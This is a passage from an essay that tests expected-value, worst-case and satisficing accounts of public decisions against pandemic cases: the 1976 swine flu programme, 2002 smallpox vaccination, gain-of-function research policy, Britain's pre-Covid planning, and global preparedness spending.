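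This is strong evidence against expected-value maximisation. A worst-case avoider would have had no reason to reconsider while a pandemic remained possible. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to make vaccine, which manufacturers needed within two weeks, from the decision to inject it. He could have set a trigger for injection, such as another outbreak of a given size. New York City did something similar on its own, taking the federal money and drawing up plans but holding back until there were signs of a pandemic.

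Waiting would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the $134 million. It would mainly have spared people the side effects of a vaccine they might not need. If a vaccine seriously harms one person in 100,000, giving it to 200 million people harms 2,000, with no benefit if the disease never comes. The doctor in charge of monitoring side effects expected some neurological complications, but nobody worked out in advance what even a low rate would mean for the programme. The size of the disadvantage Sencer described depended on how fast the states could vaccinate. Some sceptical state officials later made the untested claim that they could have done it in six weeks to two months.

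Other governments reached different decisions with the same evidence. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile. Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population.

Insurers nearly ended the American programme in the summer by refusing to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. They could not calculate the cost of handling claims from so many people, including claims with no merit. Congress was reluctant to take over the liability until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. The CDC ruled out swine flu on 5 August, so the deaths did not make a pandemic more likely, but they had made one easier to imagine, and Congress passed the law within days.

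In November and December doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Sencer and Millar argue that the benefit of vaccination would have outweighed this small risk if swine flu had been spreading. Because it was not spreading, this is a sound expected-value argument for stopping. But officials also worried that they could not describe the risk on a consent form until they had measured it, and they could imagine television pictures of paralysed patients.

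Thirty years later Sencer and Millar still defended the programme, although they accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating deserved serious debate. They called the potential waste "minimal" and the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical". They compared the two without allowing for the chance that no pandemic would come, as someone trying to avoid the worst case would.

### Smallpox

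In 2002 the government considered vaccinating people against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have kept smallpox samples. The vaccine contained a live virus and had historically killed one or two of every million first-time recipients, so vaccinating millions of people would almost certainly kill some of them.

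On 13 December 2002 President Bush ordered smallpox vaccination for about 500,000 military personnel. He also offered it to health and emergency workers, starting with roughly 500,000 people in response teams and later extending to as many as 10 million. He did not recommend it for the general public, and said the government had no information that an attack was imminent. In June, the vaccine advisers had favoured vaccinating around 20,000 civilians. By October they had raised that to about 500,000, mainly because they now wanted a team at every hospital that might receive a patient, not because anyone had published a new estimate of the risk.

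About a week after Bush's announcement, the New England Journal of Medicine published *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* by Bozzette and colleagues (2003). They simulated attacks of different sizes and assumed that health workers would isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. The expected deaths were 7 after an escape from a laboratory, 300 after an attack on a building, and about 55,000 after the most damaging attack on airports. Vaccinating health workers beforehand would save some of these lives, but the vaccine itself would kill 25 people. Vaccinating the public as well would cause 482 vaccine deaths.

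Bozzette and colleagues could therefore work out how likely an attack had to be before vaccination saved more lives than it cost:

break-even probability = deaths caused by the vaccine ÷ deaths it would prevent in an attack

Vaccinating health workers would be expected to save more lives than it took if the probability of attack was above 22% for an attack on a building, or above 0.2% for the worst airport attack. Vaccination would cause 25 deaths among them, so these thresholds imply that it would prevent roughly 110 deaths in the building attack and 12,500 in the airport attack. The threshold for vaccinating the general public would be much higher.

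Bush's plan fits these results if he thought a major attack was unlikely but more than 0.2% likely. A strict worst-case avoider would have vaccinated the public too, since that would save the most lives in a national attack. But the government never published a probability, and 0.2% is so low that intelligence analysts could hardly have shown the risk to be smaller. The plan would seem reasonable to someone optimising expected outcomes under a very wide range of beliefs, so it is poor evidence that anyone was doing so.

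The president had less influence over what happened next. The military, which could give orders, vaccinated more than 450,000 people in under six months. Civilians had to volunteer, and fewer than 40,000 had done so by the end of 2003, about 8% of the first target and less than half a percent of the 10 million. Many health workers and hospitals held back because they would bear the vaccine's risk for an uncertain benefit, and Congress did not pass a compensation law until April. Officials reported heart inflammation in some recipients in March, and in June the vaccine advisers recommended against moving on to the larger group.

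A maximiser might have stopped then too. If the side effects were twice as deadly as Bozzette and colleagues had assumed, the threshold probability for the worst attack would have risen from 0.2% to 0.4%. The fall of the Iraqi government in April had also removed one possible attacker. But officials did not announce that the probability had dropped below a threshold. The civilian programme had already stalled because the people it depended on would not take part, as the bargaining account would predict.

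### Research on dangerous pathogens

The third decision was whether to fund research that might make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, often called gain-of-function research. Supporters argue that it helps scientists recognise threats and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident or theft could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, then asked for an analysis. The pause avoided the worst case for a while, but an institution maximising expected outcomes might also wait for better information if the delay did little harm.

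The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the work. A full calculation would have looked like this:

expected net benefit = value of the research − (chance of an escape × chance that it starts a pandemic × harm done)

Gryphon Scientific could not complete the calculation in *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016). Reliable data on laboratory accidents were scarce, so its analysts mainly estimated how much riskier a modified pathogen would be than a natural one, and they described the benefits in words. A pathogen ten times as dangerous as the natural strain might still pose a negligible or an intolerable risk, depending on how often pathogens escape from laboratories. Officials therefore had no break-even figure like those in the smallpox study.

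The analysis did help officials decide which research to worry about. Gryphon Scientific found that only a small part of the research would add much to the risk of a pandemic, and the government's biosecurity advisers focused their recommendations on that part. In December 2017, when the pause ended, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted rules that required special review of a proposal if researchers could reasonably expect it to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reviewers then asked whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

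Only proposals that fell within the category had to go through the comparison, which reviewers made by judgement. American reactor regulation has two similar stages, but its staff can put a price on the radiation a safeguard would prevent. Only a handful of projects had reached the second stage by early 2023. This may be because little dangerous research was taking place, or because the officials who screened proposals read the category too narrowly.

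In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy covering more pathogens. Institutions could largely oversee one category of research themselves, while a second category needed a federal department's approval. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and ended such funding in countries such as China and Iran. That summer the National Institutes of Health told researchers to stop dozens of projects. Officials had not issued the new policy by the deadline in early September 2025.

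No new assessment of risks and benefits accompanied the order. Its supporters believed that Covid-19 had probably come from a laboratory, which would be a good reason to raise the estimated chance of an escape. But an official maximising expected outcomes would also have asked which projects could still pass at the higher estimate, as the 2017 reviewers were supposed to do. The order first stopped the whole category, whatever the merits of each project. The longer the replacement took, the more useful research the suspension was likely to block along with the dangerous research.

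## What did Britain prepare for before Covid-19?

Since 2005, British officials have prepared for disasters by describing one severe but believable version of each hazard, called the reasonable worst-case scenario, and asking hospitals, councils and other services to plan for it. In the years before Covid-19, their scenario for pandemic influenza involved at least 750,000 deaths, and their scenario for a new infectious disease involved a few hundred. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK.

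### Building a worst case

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024) explains how the method worked. It is the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, which Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, ran the process with other departments. The department responsible for a hazard described a "challenging yet plausible" version of it, and officials then estimated how likely that version was and how much harm it would do. Public services planned their capacity for that version.

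Officials left out any scenario they thought too unlikely. In 2014 and 2016 the cut-off was a chance of one in 20,000 over five years, or about one in 100,000 a year. In 2019 it was one in 100,000 over the next one to two years.

The deaths in the influenza scenario came from a short calculation:

deaths = population × share who fall ill × share of those who die

If half of a population of 67 million fell ill and 2.5% of those died, there would be 837,500 deaths. Planners also assumed that between 1% and 4% of the sick would need hospital care, or between 335,000 and 1.34 million patients.

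When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, his officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying these figures overstates expected deaths, because 3% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, while 750,000 is the toll of an exceptionally bad one. The result is 22,500 deaths a year, whereas the three pandemics killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK, an average of about 2,700 a year over the century. Allowing for population growth would not close the gap. An expected-value maximiser would need a probability for each level of severity, which a single scenario cannot provide.

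### A mild pandemic in 2009

Britain first used its influenza plans in a real pandemic in 2009, when a new strain of swine flu spread from Mexico. In July the government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. It cut this to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as doctors learned how mild the illness usually was. The official death toll was 457.

The government had already stockpiled antiviral drugs for about half the population, and it set out to raise that to 80%. It also ordered enough vaccine for everyone. One of its two vaccine contracts had no break clause, so ministers had to negotiate a smaller order, taking about 35 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline instead of 60 million. Preparing for the pandemic and responding to it cost about £1.2 billion.

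British officials lowered their worst case twice in three months, which was better than their American counterparts in 1976, who never gave a probability that they could revise. But the British had signed contracts that matched the original figure, and they were still bound by them after lowering it. An institution trying to avoid the worst case would have bought vaccine for everyone, but so would one maximising expected outcomes, if it thought in the spring that a severe pandemic was fairly likely. The maximiser would probably have paid extra for a break clause, because the clause's value depends on the chance that the pandemic turns out to be mild.

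In 2010 Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response to the swine flu pandemic and judged it proportionate and effective overall. She wanted future vaccine contracts to be easier to leave. Hallett notes that Hine was also uneasy about reasonable worst-case scenarios because people could mistake them for predictions. Hine's leading recommendation was that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep their response in proportion to the risk.

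### Two scenarios and a gap between them

After Hine's review, the Department of Health published a new pandemic strategy in 2011, which it had still not replaced when Hallett reported in July 2024. Until Covid-19 arrived, the national risk assessments contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | New disease: deaths | New disease: casualties |
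|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials based their figures for a new disease on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them. SARS killed a far larger share of the people it infected than the influenza officials imagined, but health workers stopped it by finding and isolating the people who had it. The UK had four cases and no deaths. Covid-19 was also a coronavirus, but it spread as widely as influenza.

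Officials had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic because they assumed that influenza was representative of pandemics in general. The likelihood cut-off can't explain the omission. Two dangerous new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared within ten years of each other, so it would have been hard to argue that the yearly chance of one spreading worldwide was below one in 100,000. In 2013, the officials' expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that a new infectious disease was likely to appear, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact any further. Hallett concluded that it was a "fundamental error" to leave out a pandemic caused by a new pathogen.

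The influenza scenario was large enough. Covid-19 killed fewer than a third as many people as planners had imagined, although it would have killed many more without lockdowns and vaccines. The more serious fault was in the planned response. Planners described how an influenza pandemic would unfold without countermeasures, explaining that the effect of countermeasures was too hard to predict. The 2011 strategy stated that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. It relied on people voluntarily following public health advice, with a strong presumption against legal restrictions.

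Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a strategy for dealing with a disaster instead of preventing one. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had not considered seriously enough how to stop a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan for when everything else failed. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had complained in a 2013 letter to the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment much less consistently for prevention than for handling emergencies. He repeated the point twice in 2014.

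If planners treat the number of infections as fixed, they cannot see any benefit in measures that would reduce it, such as mass testing or quarantine at the border. They can only compare ways of coping with the sick and the dead. An expected-value maximiser and a worst-case avoider would both choose badly if they relied on a scenario like this.

### Exercises

Officials could have found the gap when they rehearsed their plans in 2016. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated an outbreak of MERS in England. Exercise Cygnus, in October, was a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic with more than 950 participants. Its scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early.

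The report on Cygnus found that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead could not expand enough. Some participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, and other ministers discussed pandemic influenza. They agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to control transmission, and should plan for pandemics with different characteristics. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up a work plan in April that included neither. By August the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had warned that the Department of Health had committed too few people to the work. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved many emergency planners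 to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020.

Simon would have expected a failure like Cygnus to prompt a search for better plans, and for a year or so it did. He would also have expected planners to keep searching until their plans met the standard, or to lower the standard. Instead, the board stopped meeting before it had finished its work, and the official scenario became slightly worse, rising to 820,000 deaths. The shift of staff to Brexit fits the bargaining account better, because estimates of the pandemic risk had not fallen, but Brexit had a deadline and much more political support.

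The lessons also did not reach people who could have used them. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and health bodies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing how important quarantine might be would have changed local planning.

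### Early 2020

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, examined decisions made during the pandemic. Early in 2020 the governments of the UK's four nations knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. Scientists thought about 1% of those infected might die, which would mean more than 500,000 deaths. Hallett found that the governments were still slow to act, and called February "a lost month". Ministers ordered a lockdown on 23 March, and she cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure is less certain than her finding that governments were slow, because it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without an order.

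This is hard to reconcile with worst-case avoidance. Ministers might have delayed if they thought a lockdown could cause something worse than 500,000 deaths, but nobody had worked out what a lockdown would do. They had no economic plan for one either. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for asking a whole population to stay at home for months.

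Officials had never tied the planning scenario to a decision. They had told planners to treat it as a scenario and not a prediction, which was sensible after 2009 but also made it easier to hear a figure of 500,000 deaths without acting on it. They could have agreed beforehand to impose particular restrictions once a trigger was met, such as evidence that the virus was spreading within Britain. New York City had held back its swine flu vaccinations in 1976 on much the same principle.

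### In defence of the planners

Several witnesses told the Inquiry that it was unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown pathogen. Patrick Vallance, chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, said it was not possible to have a specific response ready for every eventuality. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, warned that no amount of planning could ensure an effective response every time, because "surprises occur". But neither was defending the existing system. Vallance wanted general capabilities that would be useful against many diseases, and Letwin thought it a mistake to concentrate on likely events.

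Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, came closer to defending it. She argued that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and that the system worked by identifying the capabilities the country needed and then adapting them quickly. Her staff "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several pandemic scenarios. Influenza was also a sensible place to start, because experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

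A shared scenario also has practical advantages. A hospital, a council and a mortuary in the same city need to plan for the same number of patients and deaths, or one will become a bottleneck. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published a modelling paper on influenza that has one annex with a national planning scenario for the reasonable worst case and another with planning assumptions for local health areas. If officials had sent out six scenarios without saying which mattered most, local services might have planned for the easiest one, or for none.

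This is a good argument for giving local services one main scenario, but a weaker one for having central government consider only one. A few officials could have worked through a coronavirus pandemic without asking every mortuary in the country to do the same. A small team would also have cost very little compared with what was at stake. Government spending on Covid-19 will exceed £376 billion. If better planning saved only a thousandth of that, and a similar pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year, the planning would be worth almost £4 million a year, even without counting lives saved.

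### What kind of rule was this?

Planning for a reasonable worst-case scenario differs from worst-case avoidance, which ignores probabilities. British officials used probabilities twice, first to remove very unlikely scenarios and then to rank the rest. Choosing the worst "plausible" form of a hazard also requires a judgement about probability, even if officials never write down a number. A strict worst-case avoider would have imagined a disease that spread like influenza and killed like SARS. If half the UK population fell ill and 10% of those who fell ill died, the disease would kill more than three million people.

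Officials did not maximise expected value either. The risk assessment plots each scenario on a grid by likelihood and impact. In the 2022 edition, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published in part, one likelihood band runs from 5% to 25%. A hazard could therefore become five times more likely without changing band, though that might greatly change how much someone maximising expected value would spend on it. The grid also leaves out what any precaution would cost or achieve, so officials can use it to see which risks look serious but not which precautions are worth buying.

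The closest match is satisficing. The scenario sets the demand on services, and a plan passes if they could meet it. But planners didn't always require services to meet all of it. Under the 2011 strategy, they aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, although the strategy's own assumptions implied a worst case of more than 750,000. They chose this lower target presumably because they thought it was as much as services could manage. Nobody had to show that services could meet even that target before describing the country as prepared.

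The Inquiry wants officials to give less weight to likelihood. It agrees with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment in 2021 and argued that likelihood is often too uncertain to be the main basis for setting priorities. Giving it less weight is a reasonable response to deep uncertainty. Letwin argued that a very unlikely event with a huge impact will still have that impact if it occurs. This is true, but an expected-value calculation already includes the impact, so his argument is no reason to ignore the probability. Governments have limited money, and without some idea of likelihood they cannot choose between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for an asteroid.

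Hallett also recommends that a new strategy analyse the costs and benefits of different interventions and cover milder pandemics as well as severe ones. That would bring British planning closer to maximising expected outcomes, even though officials would put less trust in their probabilities. Her claim that the cost of preparing will be "vastly outweighed" by the cost of not preparing may well be right about Covid-19, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because in 2009 the government paid for far more vaccine than it used.

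### Plans that reassure

*Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, offers a less flattering explanation of such plans. It examines how American organisations planned for disasters they had little idea how to handle, including huge oil spills, nuclear war and the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident. Clarke called many of these plans "fantasy documents". Their main effect was to persuade the public, regulators and often the planners themselves that somebody was in control. Planners could write them without lying because they tended to compare the unfamiliar disaster with something they already knew how to manage. Evacuating people from radiation, for example, came to look like dealing with heavy traffic.

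British officials assumed that preparations for influenza would work for other pandemics. Witnesses to the Inquiry repeated the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". In 2019 an international index of health security ranked Britain among the best-prepared countries in the world. Hancock took the existence of the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board as a sign that the problem was being dealt with.

A plan for SARS might be the best British example of what Clarke describes. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the Department of Health had a national contingency plan for the disease. The Inquiry asked for it more than once and received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for themselves. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

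But "fantasy" doesn't describe all of Britain's planning. Organisations that want only reassurance don't usually invite 950 people to test their plans and then record that the plans are inadequate. Some of the work after Cygnus was also useful, since the government drew on its draft influenza legislation when it wrote the Coronavirus Act in 2020. Clarke's account better fits how the unfavourable results were handled. Ministers did not discuss the main conclusion of Cygnus at their meeting in February 2017, and many of the organisations that would have to carry out the plans never saw the report.

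Satisficing and fantasy planning can look the same from outside, because in both cases officials stop once they have an acceptable plan. But a satisficer cares whether the plan meets the standard in practice, and would treat a failed exercise as a reason to keep working. British officials behaved like satisficers for about a year after the Cygnus exercise. After that, they seem to have cared more about having a plan than about whether it worked.

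### Changes since the pandemic

The 2022 risk assessment replaced the influenza scenario with a more general one. According to the page that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials no longer assume how the disease will spread. But the scenario is still an "unmitigated pandemic", meaning one that nobody tries to stop. The public version, which the government published in August 2023, gave a figure of up to 840,000 deaths, almost the same as the 2019 figure for influenza.

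The government also published a general framework for resilience in December 2022 and a biological security strategy in June 2023. In the strategy, it promised a system for monitoring biological threats, a responsible minister and regular exercises. Hallett welcomed both documents but criticised the framework's timescales, which ran to 2030, and the strategy's lack of deadlines. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the government's crisis unit, told the Inquiry that the framework came with no new money and that "there might be less money".

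In its response to Hallett's first report, the UK Government accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. It has since changed its crisis structures and, in July 2025, published a Resilience Action Plan. It says it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations of her second report, and its response sets out actions on all of them. The first lesson in that report, as East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces it, is that planners must anticipate multiple scenarios and consider the short and long term together.

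More scenarios will not help much if officials again fail to act on their exercises. Hallett therefore asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. Officials would then have to say in public which weaknesses they had found and what they would do about each one, making it much harder to let the work lapse unnoticed, as they did in 2018. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise on this scale since Cygnus.

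## Does spending on pandemic preparedness match the expected losses?

British officials planned for one severe pandemic, while economists have estimated that pandemics of all severities cost the world an average of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The main international fund for preparedness has raised less than one billion dollars a year.

### The cost of an average year

The calculation is the expected-value rule applied to disease:

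expected annual loss = Σ yearly probability × (deaths × value of a life + economic damage), adding over all severities

Suppose a pandemic that kills 1 million people comes once in 50 years, and one that kills 30 million comes once in 150 years. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths a year from the smaller pandemic and 200,000 from the larger, even though most years have none. Economists put a monetary value on these deaths by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $1.3 million to prevent one expected death.

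Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) applied this method to influenza in *Pandemic risk*. They used records of pandemics since the 1700s and modelling for the insurance industry to estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic reaching or exceeding each level of severity. They put expected deaths at 720,000 a year and expected losses at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Most earlier studies had counted only lost income, which comes to about $80 billion. Severe pandemics like that of 1918 account for about 95% of the expected deaths.

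*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates the expected loss from all epidemic diseases at $712 billion a year, including the cost of lost schooling. It puts the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1% a year. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used epidemics since 1600 to estimate how much rarer large outbreaks are than small ones, and the most recent 20 years of data to estimate how often outbreaks of any size occur. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022), put the expected loss at $800 billion a year.

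The two teams agree less than their totals suggest. The figures from Glennerster and colleagues imply only about 240,000 deaths a year, a third of the toll that Fan and colleagues expected. Their total is higher partly because they value each death at $1.3 million, about twice what the earlier figures imply. They also spread the losses of a growing future economy evenly across the years:

annual figure = expected loss today × r ÷ (r − y)

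Here r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year of delay, and y is the growth of income per person. With r at 4% and y at 1.6%, an expected loss today of about $427 billion becomes $712 billion. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $712 billion |
| Pandemics half as likely | $356 billion |
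| Pandemics twice as likely | $1,165 billion |
| Each life worth $1 million instead of $1.3 million | $592 billion |
| No upper limit on severity short of human extinction | $1,486 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 4% | $2,136 billion |

The total depends most on the discount rate, an economic assumption, and next most on the limit set on severity. In the baseline, the worst possible pandemic kills 17.8 people per thousand each year, which matches the highest credible estimate for 1918. Nobody has data on anything worse, so the limit is largely a judgement.

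A newer model suggests a higher risk. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report from a commission of the medical journal The Lancet, drew on tens of thousands of simulated pandemics. It estimated a more than 20% chance that a pandemic killing at least 25 million people would occur within ten years. A 1% yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 would amount to only about 10% over the same period.

### What governments spend

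A large expected loss doesn't by itself justify a large budget, because an expected-value maximiser cares how much of the loss each dollar would prevent. Glennerster and colleagues therefore costed a programme in which governments would spend $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year to keep them ready. The world could then vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new virus appearing. Producing that much vaccine for Covid-19 took about two years. After allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them, the researchers found that the programme would be worth over $500 billion more than waiting for the next pandemic before investing.

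Companies are unlikely to build this capacity themselves because they would earn much less from it than it is worth to society. Covid-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while the capacity to produce one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021, according to one estimate.

The G20 High Level Independent Panel (2021) called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding for preparedness over five years. Lawrence Summers, who had helped produce the $500 billion estimate, co-chaired the panel. The $15 billion is about 3.5% of the $427 billion that Glennerster and colleagues' figures imply for today's expected loss, so the funding would pay for itself if it reduced pandemic losses by more than that percentage.

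Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, or roughly $800 million a year, according to a Pandemic Fund factsheet (2026). The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that countries applied for more than six times the money available. The fund values its projects at $11.5 billion, but only $1.4 billion of that is its own grants. The rest comes from recipient countries and other lenders and donors, who might have spent some of it anyway.

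Wider health funding is shrinking. *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) reports a projection that health aid in 2030 will be more than 25% below its 2024 level. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers had produced Covid-19 vaccines faster with mRNA technology than with any other.

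Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it sets no amount that any country must spend, and countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that richer countries want samples and genetic data quickly but have resisted making every company that uses them sign an enforceable contract. Poorer countries fear that without such contracts they would hand over the data and then wait for vaccines, as many did during Covid-19. Governments missed their May 2026 target for the annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new one. The United States has left the WHO.

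### Anthrax vaccine and masks

Congress first funded the US Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medical supplies, in 1999, mainly as a defence against terrorism. In the same year, *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* (Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda, 1999) estimated that the next influenza pandemic would kill 89,000 to 207,000 Americans and cost $71 billion to $167 billion, not counting disruption to commerce and society. The three researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the stockpile for most of its first two decades. If such pandemics come three times a century, their expected cost is $2 billion to $5 billion a year.

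The stockpile's purchases did not reflect this. In March 2021 the New York Times reported that, for most of the previous decade, the stockpile had spent nearly half of its annual budget of about $500 million on anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The government also bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, although few received any under the 2002 vaccination plan. But it largely failed to replace the roughly 85 million N95 masks it handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic. In early 2020 it had about 12 million usable masks, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

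Buying anthrax vaccine could have been rational. Suppose the vaccine would save 10,000 lives in a major attack, and the government values each life at $10 million. Spending $250 million a year is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 0.25%, and it would be hard to prove the chance is lower. Anthrax vaccine also has few other buyers, so its maker might stop production if the government stopped ordering. Hospitals buy masks all the time, so officials could reasonably expect the market to supply more. It failed to do so in 2020 because every country wanted masks at once.

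But this argument only justifies buying some anthrax vaccine. The same $250 million would have bought about 250 million masks at roughly a dollar each, so an official who compared the benefit of spending another dollar on vaccine or on masks would probably have moved at least part of the money to masks. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the government could use a special fund for new countermeasures only against agents that the Department of Homeland Security had declared a "material threat". Congress funded influenza preparedness largely through separate emergency votes, so nobody had to compare the two.

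Frightening scenarios probably led the government to start buying these products, since the largest smallpox purchases followed the attacks of 2001. It may have kept buying so much because of suppliers' influence. The New York Times reported that Emergent's financial interests had influenced purchases that officials were supposed to base on how best to save lives. The company replied that it had invested in protecting Americans when almost nobody else would. Emergent's influence is hard to separate from its position as the only licensed supplier, which would have given it strong bargaining power even without lobbying.

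The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2022 that the Strategic National Stockpile held most of the types of product the government's experts recommended, but often not in the recommended quantities. Officials blamed limited budgets. The stockpile therefore had targets, but falling short of them did not lead Congress to provide the money to meet them.

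### Money after the disaster

American spending on outbreaks rises sharply once one starts. Congress voted about $6 billion for pandemic influenza in 2005 and 2006, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, more than $7 billion during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and $5.4 billion for Ebola in late 2014. In April 2016, while Congress argued over money for Zika, the Obama administration diverted nearly $600 million to it, mostly unspent Ebola funds. Meanwhile, the regular federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a cut of about half after inflation. People in global health call this pattern the "cycle of panic and neglect", and the Pandemic Fund says it was created to break that cycle.

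An institution that maximises expected outcomes might well spend more after an outbreak, because the outbreak is evidence that outbreaks are more likely than people thought. The later decline in spending is harder to justify. Even if the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 1%, a decade without one is about 90% likely, so it is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. An institution that aims to avoid the worst case would not cut spending.

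Satisficing describes this pattern better, except that the standard seems to fall as time passes after a disaster, whether or not it is hard to meet. The standard does not always fall, though. Congress raised the stockpile's regular budget from $610 million in 2019 to $980 million in 2024, by which time the emergency was over.

National self-interest explains some of the gap in international funding. Fan and colleagues estimate that only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths a year occur in high-income countries, so a rich government that counts only its own citizens has much less reason to pay for laboratories abroad. Preparedness is also a public good, because when one country stops an outbreak, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2021) describes the problem as a failure to finance such goods.

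But this can't explain why the United States has not built more vaccine capacity for itself. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that an American programme on its own would leave the country $61 billion ($183 per person) better off than waiting. Brazil would gain $15 billion by acting alone.

Voters may be part of the reason governments spend little on preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in about 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but the study found no such gain from spending on preparedness. It estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, yet each year from 1985 to 2004 the government spent around $3 billion on relief and less than $200 million on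 preparedness.

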